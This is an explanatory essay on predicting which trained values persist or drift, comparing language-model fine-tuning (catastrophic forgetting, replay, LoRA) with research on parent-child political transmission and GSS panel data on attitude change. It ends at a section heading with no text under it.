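# Predicting which trained values persist and which drift under later learning

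## What it means for a trained value to persist or drift

A value is a lasting tendency to judge or choose in a certain direction. Nobody can observe one directly, so researchers infer it from what people answer and what they do. Children take many of their values from their parents, and political scientists and psychologists have spent decades following what becomes of those values once the children leave home. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show tendencies of the same outward kind. A model may decline to help with a burglary whatever the wording of the request, or lean to one side on taxes across hundreds of questions. It got those tendencies from training, and training often continues after it has them. (Calling them values describes the model's behaviour and leaves open whether it has any inner life.)

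Some values survive later learning and some don't. At eighteen, a girl might share her parents' loyalty to the Democratic Party and their opinion on a trade dispute. At fifty, she might still vote for Democrats but have changed her mind about trade. Similarly, a developer might train a model to be polite and to refuse requests for dangerous instructions. After an insurance company trains it further on ten thousand summaries of claims, the model might be as polite as before but answer some of the requests it used to refuse. This second example is realistic, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists safety behaviour among the things that training on new tasks can erode.

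A value persists if it stays in place after later experience or training, as the girl's party loyalty did. Drift is a lasting change in a value during that time, whether or not anyone intended it. The insurer, for example, wanted better summaries and had no view about refusals.

The word "lasting" matters in that definition because answers can differ even when the underlying value hasn't changed. People answer surveys carelessly or in a bad mood, and a model that samples its words at random can answer the same question two ways within a minute. In *Sixteen going on sixty-six*, Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) compared Americans' personalities in adolescence and fifty years later. They used extra samples, including a group of 38 people followed for only a short time, to check their scales and estimate measurement error. Without such an estimate, researchers can mistake noise for drift.

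Persistence also differs from transmission, the passing of a value from parent to child, which researchers measure by how well the parent's position predicts the child's. A daughter can share most of her father's views at eighteen and few of them at forty. Distinguishing persistence from transmission requires a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly over years. ICPSR's *Passing political views to the next generation* (2026) describes one that began in 1965 with more than 1,600 American high-school seniors and their parents and returned to them in 1973, 1982 and 1997. Surveying different people each time could show that national opinion had changed, but not which people had changed their minds. Researchers can easily do the equivalent of a panel study with a model by saving a copy before further training, then asking the saved copy and the further-trained model the same questions.

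### What "stable" can mean

In this made-up example, five people rate from 0 to 10 how important religion is to them and how important it is that children obey, once in 2000 and again in 2020.

| | Religion, 2000 | Religion, 2020 | Obedience, 2000 | Obedience, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Carla | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Dev | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Eve | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
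| Average | 6.2 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Their religious values persisted in the sense that everyone kept their rank in the group. Ana is still the most religious and Eve the least, and the rank correlation between the two dates is 1. Psychologists call this rank-order stability, which *Value Development During Adolescence* defines as constancy in the differences between individuals within a sample. But everyone's answer changed, and the group average fell by two points.

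Obedience shows the opposite pattern. Three of the five people gave the same answer as before, and the average did not move, but Ana and Eve swapped the top and bottom ranks, which makes the rank correlation −0.6. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that attitudes to obedience had held firm while religion collapsed, and would conclude the opposite from the correlations alone.

A claim that a value is stable means little unless we know which kind of stability the researcher measured. Damian and colleagues separately calculated rank-order stability, change in the average, change in individuals, and the stability of each person's overall profile. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, a panel study of 465 high-school students, also treats averages and rank order separately.

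The distinction also applies to models, but experimenters usually have a handful of models rather than a thousand respondents, so they average over questions instead. For example, they might measure the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses before and after further training. That share behaves like the bottom row of the table, since a model could refuse 90 requests in 100 both times but not the same 90. Rank stability applies only when there are several models to compare, such as five that began with different opinions and then went through identical further training.

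### The stages of training

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. The weights start as random numbers, and developers adjust them through training rather than by hand.

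Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model works through a huge general body of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In the notation of the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ is all the weights. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant. It may well have leanings already, since much of what people write consists of judging and recommending things.

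Midtraining comes next, though some developers don't use the term and others use it differently. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an intermediate stage in which the model still predicts the next token, but on a much smaller collection of text chosen for a purpose, often mathematics, code, or questions with answers. The method isn't limited to teaching skills. A developer could also write documents about how an assistant should behave and include them in the collection.

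Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. For chatbots of the usual design, SFT uses the same next-token prediction as before, on different data. In preference optimisation, a person or another model marks one of two responses as better, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In the reinforcement learning that often follows, the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a program that checks whether a sum is right or whether code runs. It may also come from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict human preferences, so preference optimisation and reinforcement learning overlap in practice.

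Post-training, the part of training that deals most directly with how an assistant should behave, is much shorter than the training before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and releases their data, code and intermediate versions. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining used 100 billion, under 2% as many. For the larger of the two model sizes, training the base model took about 47 days, including a short stage on long documents. Post-training took about nine days, including several runs of each stage to find good settings.

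Training can continue after a model is released. Developers update models by fine-tuning them again, and other organisations fine-tune them for their own purposes, such as giving a customer-service bot a house style or teaching a model the vocabulary of patents. The people doing this may not know which values the original developer trained into the model, or how.

### Why new training can overwrite old behaviour

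All of these stages change the model by the same basic operation. Training software runs some text through the model and computes a loss, a number that is large when the model did badly at whatever the stage asks of it. For every weight, the software then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

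The learning rate sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this a great many times.

That rule takes no account of earlier training. The insurer's ten thousand summaries contain no requests for dangerous instructions, so the loss on them is the same whether or not the model still refuses such requests. But many of the weights that help produce a refusal also help produce a summary, and training adjusts them in whichever direction lowers the loss on the summaries. Any effect on refusals is a side effect. It may be negligible or even favourable, but nothing in the training preserves them.

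Researchers call the loss of earlier learned behaviour during later training catastrophic forgetting. The field of continual learning tries to prevent it by finding ways to train a model on a sequence of new tasks or data while keeping what it learned before. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem with a tiny model trained on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with only the last three digits kept. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

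Their remedy in the same demonstration was replay, which means mixing other training data, usually from an earlier stage or written by the model itself, into the new training. Before each new task they had the model generate examples of the old ones, and training on those alongside the new material kept the old skills intact. In symbols, the loss becomes

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed data

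where λ sets how much the past counts. Now a weight that helps with summaries at the expense of refusals pays a price, provided that the replayed data has refusals in it. Developers do something like this as a matter of course. Tu and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, whose midtraining mix was 30% new material and 70% the ordinary pretraining blend.

Values can be harder to replay than a skill like arithmetic because developers may not know which values a model has. A developer who hasn't noticed that a model is unusually frank about its own mistakes won't think to include examples of frankness.

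Wash-out, a narrower term than forgetting, is the erosion of a trained behaviour by later training that is harmless and unrelated to it. The insurer's case is an example. If the insurer had trained the model to comply with dangerous requests, the change would also be drift, but explaining it wouldn't require a theory of forgetting. Losses can also differ in depth. Hou and colleagues point to work on "spurious" forgetting, in which a model seems to have lost an ability but has only stopped applying it, so the ability can be recovered. A value might likewise disappear from a model's answers and still be easy to restore.

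Anyone fine-tuning a model must also decide which weights to train. Full-parameter fine-tuning trains all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added layers. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer numbers to train. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, a typical addition might have 131,000. Old behaviour can still change even though the original weights don't, because the added layers alter the output for old inputs as well as new ones. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) gives the common view that LoRA tends to forget less than full fine-tuning but still forgets enough to be a serious problem. Marek and colleagues are more sceptical, and warn that a method that learns less does not necessarily forget less.

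### Four candidate predictors

Four factors might predict which values will last in families, and each has a rough counterpart in a training run.

Salience is how often and how prominently the learner encounters signals of a value. Parents who argue about politics every night at dinner make their politics more salient than parents who vote but never mention it do. In training, salience depends partly on how many documents or examples carry the value, and partly on whether they state it outright or only imply it through conduct.

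Consistency is how far the signals a learner receives agree, across sources and over time. A child can hear a great deal about politics and still end up confused if the father says one thing and the mother another. According to ICPSR, the political scientist Clinton M. Jenkins studies another kind of consistency, whether a parent's views on different issues are uniformly liberal or conservative. A training run is inconsistent when its midtraining documents praise candour and its preference data rewards flattery. Some of the resulting weight updates then oppose each other.

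Timing, meaning how early in development or training the learner meets the value, is the hardest of the four to isolate. A value from pretraining differs from one added by SFT in more than its date. It probably came with far more text, and it has already lasted through all the training between pretraining and the test, while a value from the last stage hasn't yet been through any later training. These differences make it hard to test the common belief that values learned early persist. Studies of children have the same problem, since a belief that someone acquired at six and still holds at thirty has lasted through 24 years in which it could have been dropped. A fair test of timing would teach the same value in the same amount at different points, and then apply the same later training in each case. Experimenters can arrange that with models but not with families.

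Later exposure is everything the learner encounters after acquiring the value. For the girl in the example, it might be university, a marriage, a job or a move to another state. For a model, it is whatever comes next in training, and its effect depends on how much data there is, how closely the data relates to the value, how high the learning rate is and how much replay is used. One difference that could turn out to be large is that people partly choose their later surroundings, while a model doesn't choose its next dataset. Someone who likes her parents' politics, for example, may well marry someone who shares them.

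With these in hand the question becomes a forecast: given how a value was acquired and what comes next, how much of it will remain? "How much" can be a number. Suppose a model makes some choice in 20% of test cases before anyone teaches it the value, in 80% afterwards, and in 50% once a customer has fine-tuned it on something else. Teaching added 60 points and 30 of them are left:

share remaining = (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5

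If the figure had gone back to its starting level of 20%, none of the training's effect would remain, even though the model would still make the choice one time in five. The starting level is harder to measure in people because no one surveys children before their parents have influenced them, so researchers have to compare them with the children of other parents.

A forecast in this sense has to be made before the later training, or the later decades of a person's life, and it has to beat the guess that nothing will change. It also has to draw on more than the 80%. Two models, or two eighteen-year-olds, can give the same answers today after acquiring them in quite different ways. The four factors are useful only if knowing that history and what learning comes next improves the forecast over knowing the answers alone.

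## Parents and children in the Michigan panel, 1965 to 1997

Researchers used to study political inheritance by asking adults which party their parents had supported. This method tends to make families look more alike than they are, because someone who never knew how her father voted may assume that he voted as she does. For its 1965 panel, the University of Michigan instead interviewed a national sample of 1,669 high-school seniors and, for most of them, independently interviewed a parent. In early results published in 1968, the political scientists M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi reported that the resemblance between parents and children varied greatly from one attitude to another and was weaker than people's recollections had suggested.

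*Politics Across Generations* (Jennings, Stoker and Bowers, 1999; revised version in the *Journal of Politics*, 2009) follows the families through all four waves, ending in 1997, when the seniors were about 50. Of the original seniors, 935 took part in every wave, and 636 of the 1,556 original parent-child pairs remained in the study. In 1997 the researchers also sent questionnaires to the seniors' own children aged 15 and over and got back 778 of a possible 1,435, so the study covers the seniors first as children and later as parents.

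Losing this many respondents could make values look more persistent than they were. A senior who broke with her parents and moved across the country may have been harder to find in 1997 than one who stayed in town and kept going to her parents' church.

### Transmission as a slope

Jennings and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line to the pairs:

child's score = a + b × parent's score

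The slope, b, measures transmission. If it is 0, knowing the parent's position doesn't help predict the child's. If it is 1, parents who differ by some amount have children who differ, on average, by the same amount. Party identification, for example, is measured on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. With a slope of .55, parents three points apart would have children about 1.65 points apart on average.

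Why not use an ordinary correlation? The two are related by

correlation = b × (spread of parents' scores / spread of children's scores)

Suppose the slope is .5 and parents' and children's answers are equally spread out, so the correlation is also .5. If the spread of the children's answers later grows by a third, the correlation drops to .375, even though a given difference between parents still predicts the same difference between children. The distribution of American opinion changed a good deal over these 32 years, and Jennings and colleagues chose slopes because such changes affect them much less.

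The slope also doesn't reflect changes that everyone shares. Trust in the federal government fell sharply during the study. If every child's trust had fallen by the same amount, the intercept a would have fallen and the slope b would not have changed. So the slope is closer to a measure of rank-order stability than of stability in the average.

### What passed on and how long it lasted

In the 2009 article, the 1965 slope was .55 for party identification, .43 for religiosity and .17 for political trust. The 1999 version describes the traits parents passed on best as concrete, salient, long-lived and emotionally charged. Party loyalty has all four qualities. A parent can tell a child "we're Democrats" and repeat it at every election, while trust in government is a vaguer judgement about an institution whose members keep changing.

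To see how much of the agreement between parents and children lasted, Jennings and colleagues used the parents' 1965 answers to predict the seniors' answers in 1973, 1982 and 1997. By 1973, when the seniors were about 26, agreement had fallen on every trait where it had been more than slight in 1965, except political knowledge. Later declines were much smaller. At 50, the seniors' answers still reflected their parents' 1965 positions reasonably strongly on the traits where agreement had started high.

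Most of the loss happened in the first eight years after high school. Projecting the yearly rate from ages 18 to 26 forward would have predicted far too much change in middle age. Young adults go to college, start jobs and marry in those years, so the many new influences might explain the timing, but so might something about being young.

Comparing children with their parents' 1965 answers is a strict test, because the parents could change too. Jennings and colleagues therefore compared the two generations' answers from the same year as well. For most measures this made little difference in 1973 and 1982. But on school prayer, school integration, and business versus labour, the same-year resemblance was clearly higher, and for prayer and business versus labour it ended up somewhat above its 1965 level. Jennings and colleagues think the children had inherited a disposition that led them to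 respond to new events as their parents did. That may be right, but parents and children who read the same news and live in similar places could also change in similar ways without any inheritance, and children might also have influenced their parents.

Critics had also wondered whether the class of 1965 was unusual, since it came of age during Vietnam and Watergate. In the third generation, resemblance between children aged 16 to 20 in 1997 and their parents mostly equalled or exceeded that of the original pairs at a similar age, and the figures for party identification were almost identical. The later pairs also answered questions that weren't asked in 1965. In the 2009 article, parent-child resemblance on abortion was .70, well above the figure for party identification in the original pairs. So opinions on a vivid enough issue can pass on as strongly as party loyalty, although abortion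 is so closely tied to religion that churches may explain some of that resemblance.

### Political homes and steady parents

Psychologists' social learning theory holds that children pick up what the people around them model and reinforce. It implies that transmission should be stronger where the cues are stronger. The Michigan researchers tested this with two measures. Family politicisation is how much politics figured in the home, which makes it a measure of salience. Parental stability is how little the parent's own answer to a question changed between waves, which they used as a sign of consistent cues. In outline, with P for politicisation and S for stability, the model is:

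child = a + b₁ × parent + b₂ × P + b₃ × S + b₄ × (parent × P) + b₅ × (parent × S)

Collecting the terms that contain the parent's score gives the slope for a particular kind of family:

slope = b₁ + b₄ × P + b₅ × S

The Supreme Court had ruled against official prayers in public schools in 1962 and 1963, so school prayer was a current issue, but many families probably had little to say about it. In the 2009 article, the slope for school prayer rose from about zero where cues were weakest to .44 where they were strongest. If P and S run from 0 to 1, then b₁ is roughly zero and b₄ and b₅ add up to about .44, so a family halfway up both scales would have a slope of about .22. If a family didn't discuss politics and the parent's view was unstable, knowing the parent's view would not improve a forecast of the child's.

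School integration was an exception. In politicised homes, children's views on it were further from their parents' than the theory predicted, which Jennings and colleagues attribute to the civil rights movement. Teenagers who often heard politics discussed at home were also more likely to follow the news from Birmingham and Selma and form their own opinions of it. These discussions seem to have made some children more receptive to outside views that contradicted their parents'.

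The result for parental stability is hard to interpret because the measure relies partly on parents' answers in later waves, after the children had left home. A father who held one view until 1970 and then changed his mind counts as unstable, even though his daughter heard a consistent message throughout her childhood. She may even have influenced the change. People also tend to hold on to opinions they care about, so stability partly reflects how much an issue mattered to the parents. The 1999 version describes the measure as an indicator of both parental salience and cue-giving.

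Measurement error is another problem. Noise in the parents' answers flattens the slope:

observed slope = true slope × reliability of the parent's answer

If the true slope were .40 in every family, but unstable parents answered with a reliability of .5 and stable parents with .9, the observed slopes would be .20 and .36, and stability would seem to nearly double transmission. Answers that change between waves are often just careless, so measurement error probably explains some of the stability effect. The politicisation effect is somewhat safer because it wasn't computed from changes in the same answers, but politicised parents may also answer political questions more carefully.

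### Who kept the party they grew up with

The 2009 article compares the persistence of party identification among high school seniors who shared their parents' party identification in 1965 and those who didn't. The coefficient linking party identification in 1965 to party identification in 1973 was .54 for seniors who agreed with their parents and .31 for those who disagreed. The gap nearly closed in the next period.

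So knowing how the seniors had acquired the value helped predict whether it would persist, beyond what their current answer could predict. Jennings and colleagues' explanation is that young people who took on their parents' party entered adulthood with a firmer starting point, while the others searched in their twenties and then settled down too. If so, the early difference would remain even after both groups had become equally steady in whatever they had ended up with.

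However, survey error would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a girl from a Democratic family is herself a Democrat but gives the wrong answer in 1965. She is placed in the group that disagrees with its parents, and when she answers correctly in 1973 she appears to have switched. Because most children of strong partisans lean their parents' way, wrong answers will be more common among the apparent dissenters. Her 1965 error doesn't affect the comparison between 1973 and 1982, so the gap between the groups closes. The closing gap is therefore consistent with both explanations. Asking the seniors twice within a few weeks in 1965 would have made it much easier to distinguish them.

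In another analysis of the same panel, *Why Does the Apple Fall Far from the Tree* (Dinas, 2014) found that the children most likely to adopt their parents' views at first were also the most likely to abandon them later, as they experienced politics for themselves. Dinas had predicted this because children adopt their parents' views more often when politics matters to the parents, and children of politically engaged parents tend to become engaged themselves. The same pattern appeared in other data from the United States and Britain.

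Dinas argues that a new political climate changes people only if they are engaged enough to take it in (*Children with politically engaged parents are more likely to deviate from their parents' political views in adulthood*, a 2013 LSE summary for a general audience). This would also explain the exception on school integration.

These results can be reconciled with the finding about early agreement, because agreeing with one's parents at eighteen may go with a steadier party identification on average, while agreement that came from a highly political home is more vulnerable to later events. But a forecast of persistence can't assume that salience always increases it. Salience strengthens the initial transmission, and its later effect depends on whether the political climate still supports what the parents taught.

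### The objection from genetics

Parents pass on genes as well as opinions. If inherited temperament affects politics, parents and children would resemble each other somewhat even if they never discussed politics, and the Michigan slopes would overstate what parents teach. The panel can't rule this out because it has no twins or adopted children to compare, and controlling for income or education doesn't solve the problem.

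Twin studies estimate the genetic part by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest version:

genetic share = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

If identical twins correlate at .60 on some attitude and fraternal twins at .45, the genetic share is .30, twice the difference. The environment that both twins share, including their parents' teaching, accounts for another .30 (the identical-twin correlation minus the genetic share), and everything else accounts for the remaining .40. Critics dispute the method's assumption that identical twins aren't treated more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their politics.

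*Values and Political Preferences in Childhood* (Johnston, Opertti and Keskintürk, 2026) cites twin research in which genes account for more of the variation in political ideology at around ages 20 to 25, and the shared environment accounts for less. The Michigan seniors drifted from their parents at roughly the same ages. On this reading, the home's influence faded after they left it, and some of the resemblance that remained at 50 was genetic.

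Their own survey of children aged 10 to 12 gives some support to the idea that children contribute to their own political views. Children who put more weight on tradition, conformity and security had more conservative politics, even after the researchers adjusted for the parents' values and political views. But the researchers surveyed the children only once, so the results can't show where those priorities came from.

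The best reply to the genetic objection is that transmission varied between families. A purely genetic account doesn't readily explain why a parent's view of school prayer predicted the child's view in some homes but not in others, or why the civil rights movement in particular drew children of politicised homes away from their parents' views. Genes also can't make anyone a Democrat without considerable influence from the surrounding culture. I don't think this settles the question, because parents with strong inherited dispositions might also be the ones who talk about politics and keep the same views. Politicised homes and homes with parents whose views were stable would then be the ones where children had more to inherit.

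Studies that include twins and their parents can better separate these paths. PsyPost's *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences* describes a study of more than 5,000 twins, parents and other siblings from 1,440 German families. According to the headline, the family's influence differed even between two attitudes that researchers often study together, so a single correction for genes probably won't work for every value in the Michigan data.

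Whether children get their parents' positions through genes or upbringing makes little difference for prediction, because a parent's position predicts the child's equally well either way. It does matter for the claim that salience or consistency causes positions to persist. Parents can change how they talk at home but not their children's genes, so changing how they talk would not affect any persistence that is due to genes.

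### Children who get their parents wrong

A different criticism is that a match between parent and child may not be transmission. If a son wrongly believes his Republican mother is a Democrat, and becomes a Republican because he dislikes what he thinks are her politics, a survey would still count the match as transmission. Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, argue that transmission requires the child to perceive the parent's party and then choose to adopt it. They used two American datasets in which children reported their own party and what they believed their parents' party to be, and they sorted the answers into Republican, independent and Democrat.

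| | Mothers, 1988 | Fathers, 1988 | Mothers, 2006–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the parent's party and shared it | 46.5% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Knew it and rejected it | 23.3% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Got it wrong and adopted the mistaken version | 18.5% | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Got it wrong and rejected the mistaken version | 11.7% | 12.3% | 13.0% |

In each sample, fewer than half of the children both knew their parent's party and shared it. Children apparently adopted the party they believed their parent had almost as readily when they were wrong as when they were right. In the first column, about 67% of the children who were right about their mother's party adopted it, and about 61% of those who were wrong adopted the party they thought she had.

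The correlations fit this as well. Mothers' actual party correlated at .70 with what their children believed it to be in 1988, and that belief correlated at .51 with the children's own party. If mothers' party were related to their children's only through this belief, the two would correlate at about .70 × .51 = .36. The actual correlation was .39, which leaves little for a direct path to explain.

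This seriously challenges the idea of children as passive recipients, but it is less of a problem for the Michigan slopes, because interpreting them doesn't require that children perceive their parents correctly. Misperception usually flattens a slope, and that flattening is part of what the slope measures. The accidental matches do inflate it, by an amount that depends on how common they are.

Ojeda and Hatemi's numbers also have two weaknesses. People reported their parents' party and their own in the same survey, and those in the 1988 sample were about 34 on average. Someone who has become a Republican may come to remember her mother as one partly because of her own politics. And with only three categories, unrelated people would often match by chance, so "knew and shared" isn't an accurate count of the people whose parents successfully taught them their party.

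The two-step model is most useful for explaining how salience works. In the 2006–08 data, children who had heard more political talk at home were better at identifying their mother's party, but they weren't detectably more likely to adopt the party they believed was hers. In the 1988 data, emotional and practical support from parents was associated with adopting the party children believed their parents held, but not with identifying it accurately, so a child who is mistaken about a supportive parent's party may adopt the wrong one.

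Hatemi and Ojeda (2020), in *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization*, found the same division in 4,852 parent-child pairs from three studies. Politicisation helped children recognise their parents' party. Closeness to their parents and the strength of their parents' values made children want to be like them. More education made children more likely to reject the party they believed their parents supported. PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* lists the Michigan panel among the three datasets, so the criticism draws partly on the same families.

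Parents who supported different parties passed on their party identification much less. In the 1988 data, the correlation between a mother's party and her child's was .48 when the parents shared a party and .21 when they didn't. For fathers, the correlations were .48 and .09. This comparison is better evidence that consistency aids transmission than the stability of one parent's answers, because it directly measures whether two sources in the same home agreed. Ojeda and Hatemi point out that salience may still play a part, because couples who disagree might avoid the subject.

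### Consistent ideologies and newer evidence

In a study in press at *Political Behavior* in 2026, Clinton M. Jenkins used the 1973 wave to pair the seniors with their parents and the 1997 wave to pair them with their children. According to ICPSR, parents with high ideological constraint, meaning uniformly liberal or uniformly conservative views, were significantly more likely to pass on their attitudes than parents with mixed views.

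Consistency could help parents pass on their views by making those views easier to guess. A son who knows that his mother is conservative on taxes, crime and prayer can guess her opinion on welfare even if she has never mentioned it. If her views are mixed, he has to learn them one at a time. But parents with consistent views are probably also more interested in politics, so part of the apparent effect of consistency may again be due to salience. Each comparison uses a single year, so it doesn't measure how long the inherited views lasted.

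Most of the panel's evidence begins at age 18, after children have first acquired these views. Keskintürk, Johnston and Vaisey (2026), in *The Emerging Structure of Political Preferences in Childhood*, surveyed 228 children aged 10 to 12 and 173 of their parents in North Carolina between October 2024 and August 2025. Of the children whose parents identified with a party, 53% named the same one. Parents and children matched most closely on candidates, parties, abortion, immigration and guns. On most other issues, the correlation was below about .25. The ranking is much the same as in 1965, with vivid and partisan subjects at the top, and it appears years before children leave home.

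But children did not match their parents more closely when the parents were more interested in politics, which fits poorly with the Michigan result on politicisation. The parents were unusually well educated and the sample was small, so a real effect might not have shown up. It's also possible that everyone in the survey had heard so much about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris that parents' own interest made little difference.

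Smith and Wang (2025), in *House party*, used Florida's voter registry instead of a survey, so their results don't depend on what children remember or believe about their parents. They examined more than 683,000 households in 2014 that had a registered voter aged 18 to 20 and another aged 35 to 60. The young voters' party registration tended to follow that of the older people at the address and that of residents close to their own age. The registry doesn't record who is whose parent. Smith and Wang also excluded young people who had moved out and registered elsewhere, and one would have to track those people to find out whether the household's party lasts.

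## Lasting and passing change in the General Social Survey panels

Suppose a woman agrees in 2006 that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home, and disagrees in 2008. She may have changed her mind for good, or the second answer may have been a slip. Two interviews aren't enough to determine which, and this is one reason the Michigan results on seniors who disagreed with their parents were hard to interpret.

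A third interview, in 2010, helps show whether her view really changed. If it did, she will probably still disagree, and if the 2008 answer was a slip, she will probably go back to agreeing. People can slip twice, so one woman's answers prove little, but the pattern across two thousand people is informative.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this idea to the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the GSS followed three samples, interviewing each person three times at intervals of about two years. Kiley and Vaisey analyzed answers to 183 questions about politics, race, religion, gender, trust and everyday habits. The GSS didn't interview the respondents' parents, so these panels provide evidence about persistence in adults but not about transmission from parents.

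### Two accounts of a changed answer

Under what Kiley and Vaisey call active updating, a change becomes the person's new starting point:

answer now = previous answer + anything new

The woman who moved from agreeing to disagreeing stays there until something else moves her. She needn't have reasoned her way to the new view or learned anything true. Under settled dispositions, each person has a fixed baseline, and passing influences push the answer away from it for a while:

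answer now = personal baseline + passing influences

In the terms used for values so far, active updating is drift. Under settled dispositions the value persists and only the answers move.

Both accounts are compatible with answers that change a lot or a little. Someone with no view on foreign aid who picks an answer at random each time counts as settled, because his answers vary around a fixed baseline. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, examined this kind of variation in 544 items from ten panel datasets. People's attitudes were stable on average over the long term but often varied a great deal in the short term. Some people held steady on every issue.

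The two accounts lead to different forecasts of the third answer. Under active updating, the best guess is the second answer, and the first adds nothing. Under settled dispositions, the first two answers are equally good evidence of the baseline, so the best guess is their average. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two forecasts in one equation:

expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

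The parameter φ (phi) is the share of the predictive weight given to the second answer. It is .5 if both earlier answers are equally useful and approaches 1 if only the second one matters. If α is 0 and β is 1, someone who answered 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale has an expected third answer of 3 when φ is .5 and 3.8 when φ is .9.

The other parameter, β (beta), measures how well the first two answers together predict the third. It is 0 if everyone answers at random and close to 1 if there is little random variation. A question can have a high φ even if hardly anyone changes their answer, as long as those who do keep their new answer.

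### An example with 2,259 people

GSS interviewers ask whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered this question in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and the second.

These 257 people each said yes once and no once in the first two interviews, so their third answer had to match one of the two. If everyone's baseline were fixed, the order of the first two answers would make no difference, and about half of the group, or 129 people, would be expected to repeat their second answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that there is evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, under 1% of the sample.

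That figure is probably too low. If 37 of the 257 had changed for good and half of the other 220 had also kept their second answer, 147 people would have kept it (37 + 110). By this estimate, there were about twice as many lasting changers as the excess over an even split, or 1.6% of the sample. That is still very small, even though this was one of the more changeable questions, with a φ of .62, higher than that of three-quarters of the items.

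### Results for the 183 questions

For 75 of the questions, about 40%, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating. An equation with φ fixed at .5 fit better than one with φ free to vary, after a penalty for the extra parameter. Most of the φ estimates were between .5 and .6. Using the same method as for the abortion question, they found lasting change in under 1% of the sample for most items and in no more than 5% for any. Lasting change would still be rare if these figures were doubled.

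For most questions, a person's answer from four years ago predicts their present answer about as well as their answer from two years ago. Averaging a person's past answers will therefore usually give a better forecast than treating each new answer as their new position.

In several topic areas, including gender, family, race, civil liberties and confidence in institutions, more than half of the questions showed no updating. Kiley and Vaisey infer that most people have settled views on gender, family and race by the time they turn 18. They hesitate to call views on race settled, though, because many of the answers were so inconsistent. The inference about age 18 is also indirect, because the youngest respondents were already 18, and a 60-year-old whose views stayed the same from 2006 to 2010 could have changed them at 35. Kiley and Vaisey call for more surveys of children and adolescents.

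Some views were still changing in early adulthood. Among the 108 questions with at least some updating, age made a consistent difference for 22, and in most of these younger respondents made more of the lasting changes. Respondents showed no sign of updating after age 30 on whether most people can be trusted, whether they were liberal or conservative, whether doctors should let terminal patients die, and whether companies should make special efforts to hire women. This fits the Michigan panel, in which most of the drift away from parents' views happened between ages 18 and 26.

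On eight of the 22 questions, the pattern was reversed, and older people were more likely to make lasting changes in their views. One of these questions was whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that many people don't form a clear opinion on such an issue until they have to. If so, a person's age may matter less than whether she has had to face it. Another 86 questions showed some updating but no consistent age pattern, so youth is a weaker predictor of drift than the idea of impressionable years implies.

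### Changes that other people help to keep

Changes in church attendance, going to bars, gun ownership and party affiliation were among the most lasting. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to something outside the person that helps maintain each change. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, who give her a reason to go back. A gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. Switching parties can mean changing a public registration, whereas someone can stop identifying as conservative without anyone noticing. Registration can't be the whole explanation for party affiliation, since some states don't register voters by party.

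Party affiliation had the highest φ of all the political questions, and people of every age updated it. A high φ means only that people who switch parties tend to stay switched. Few people switch in any two years, so this result is compatible with party being among the things that Michigan parents passed on most successfully. Liberal or conservative identity, by contrast, was practically fixed after 30. Kiley and Vaisey take this as a sign that people change their party to match their ideology more than the reverse.

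A lasting change in answers can also occur without any change in values. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all 183 items because the president changed. In the 2008–2012 panel, where Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first and second interviews, φ was .95. In the 2010–2014 panel, with Obama in office throughout, it was .57. A loyal Democrat who distrusted the Bush administration and trusted the Obama administration had the same values throughout. Questions about whether the government spends too much or too little have a similar problem, because actual spending changes between interviews.

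### Gay rights and marijuana

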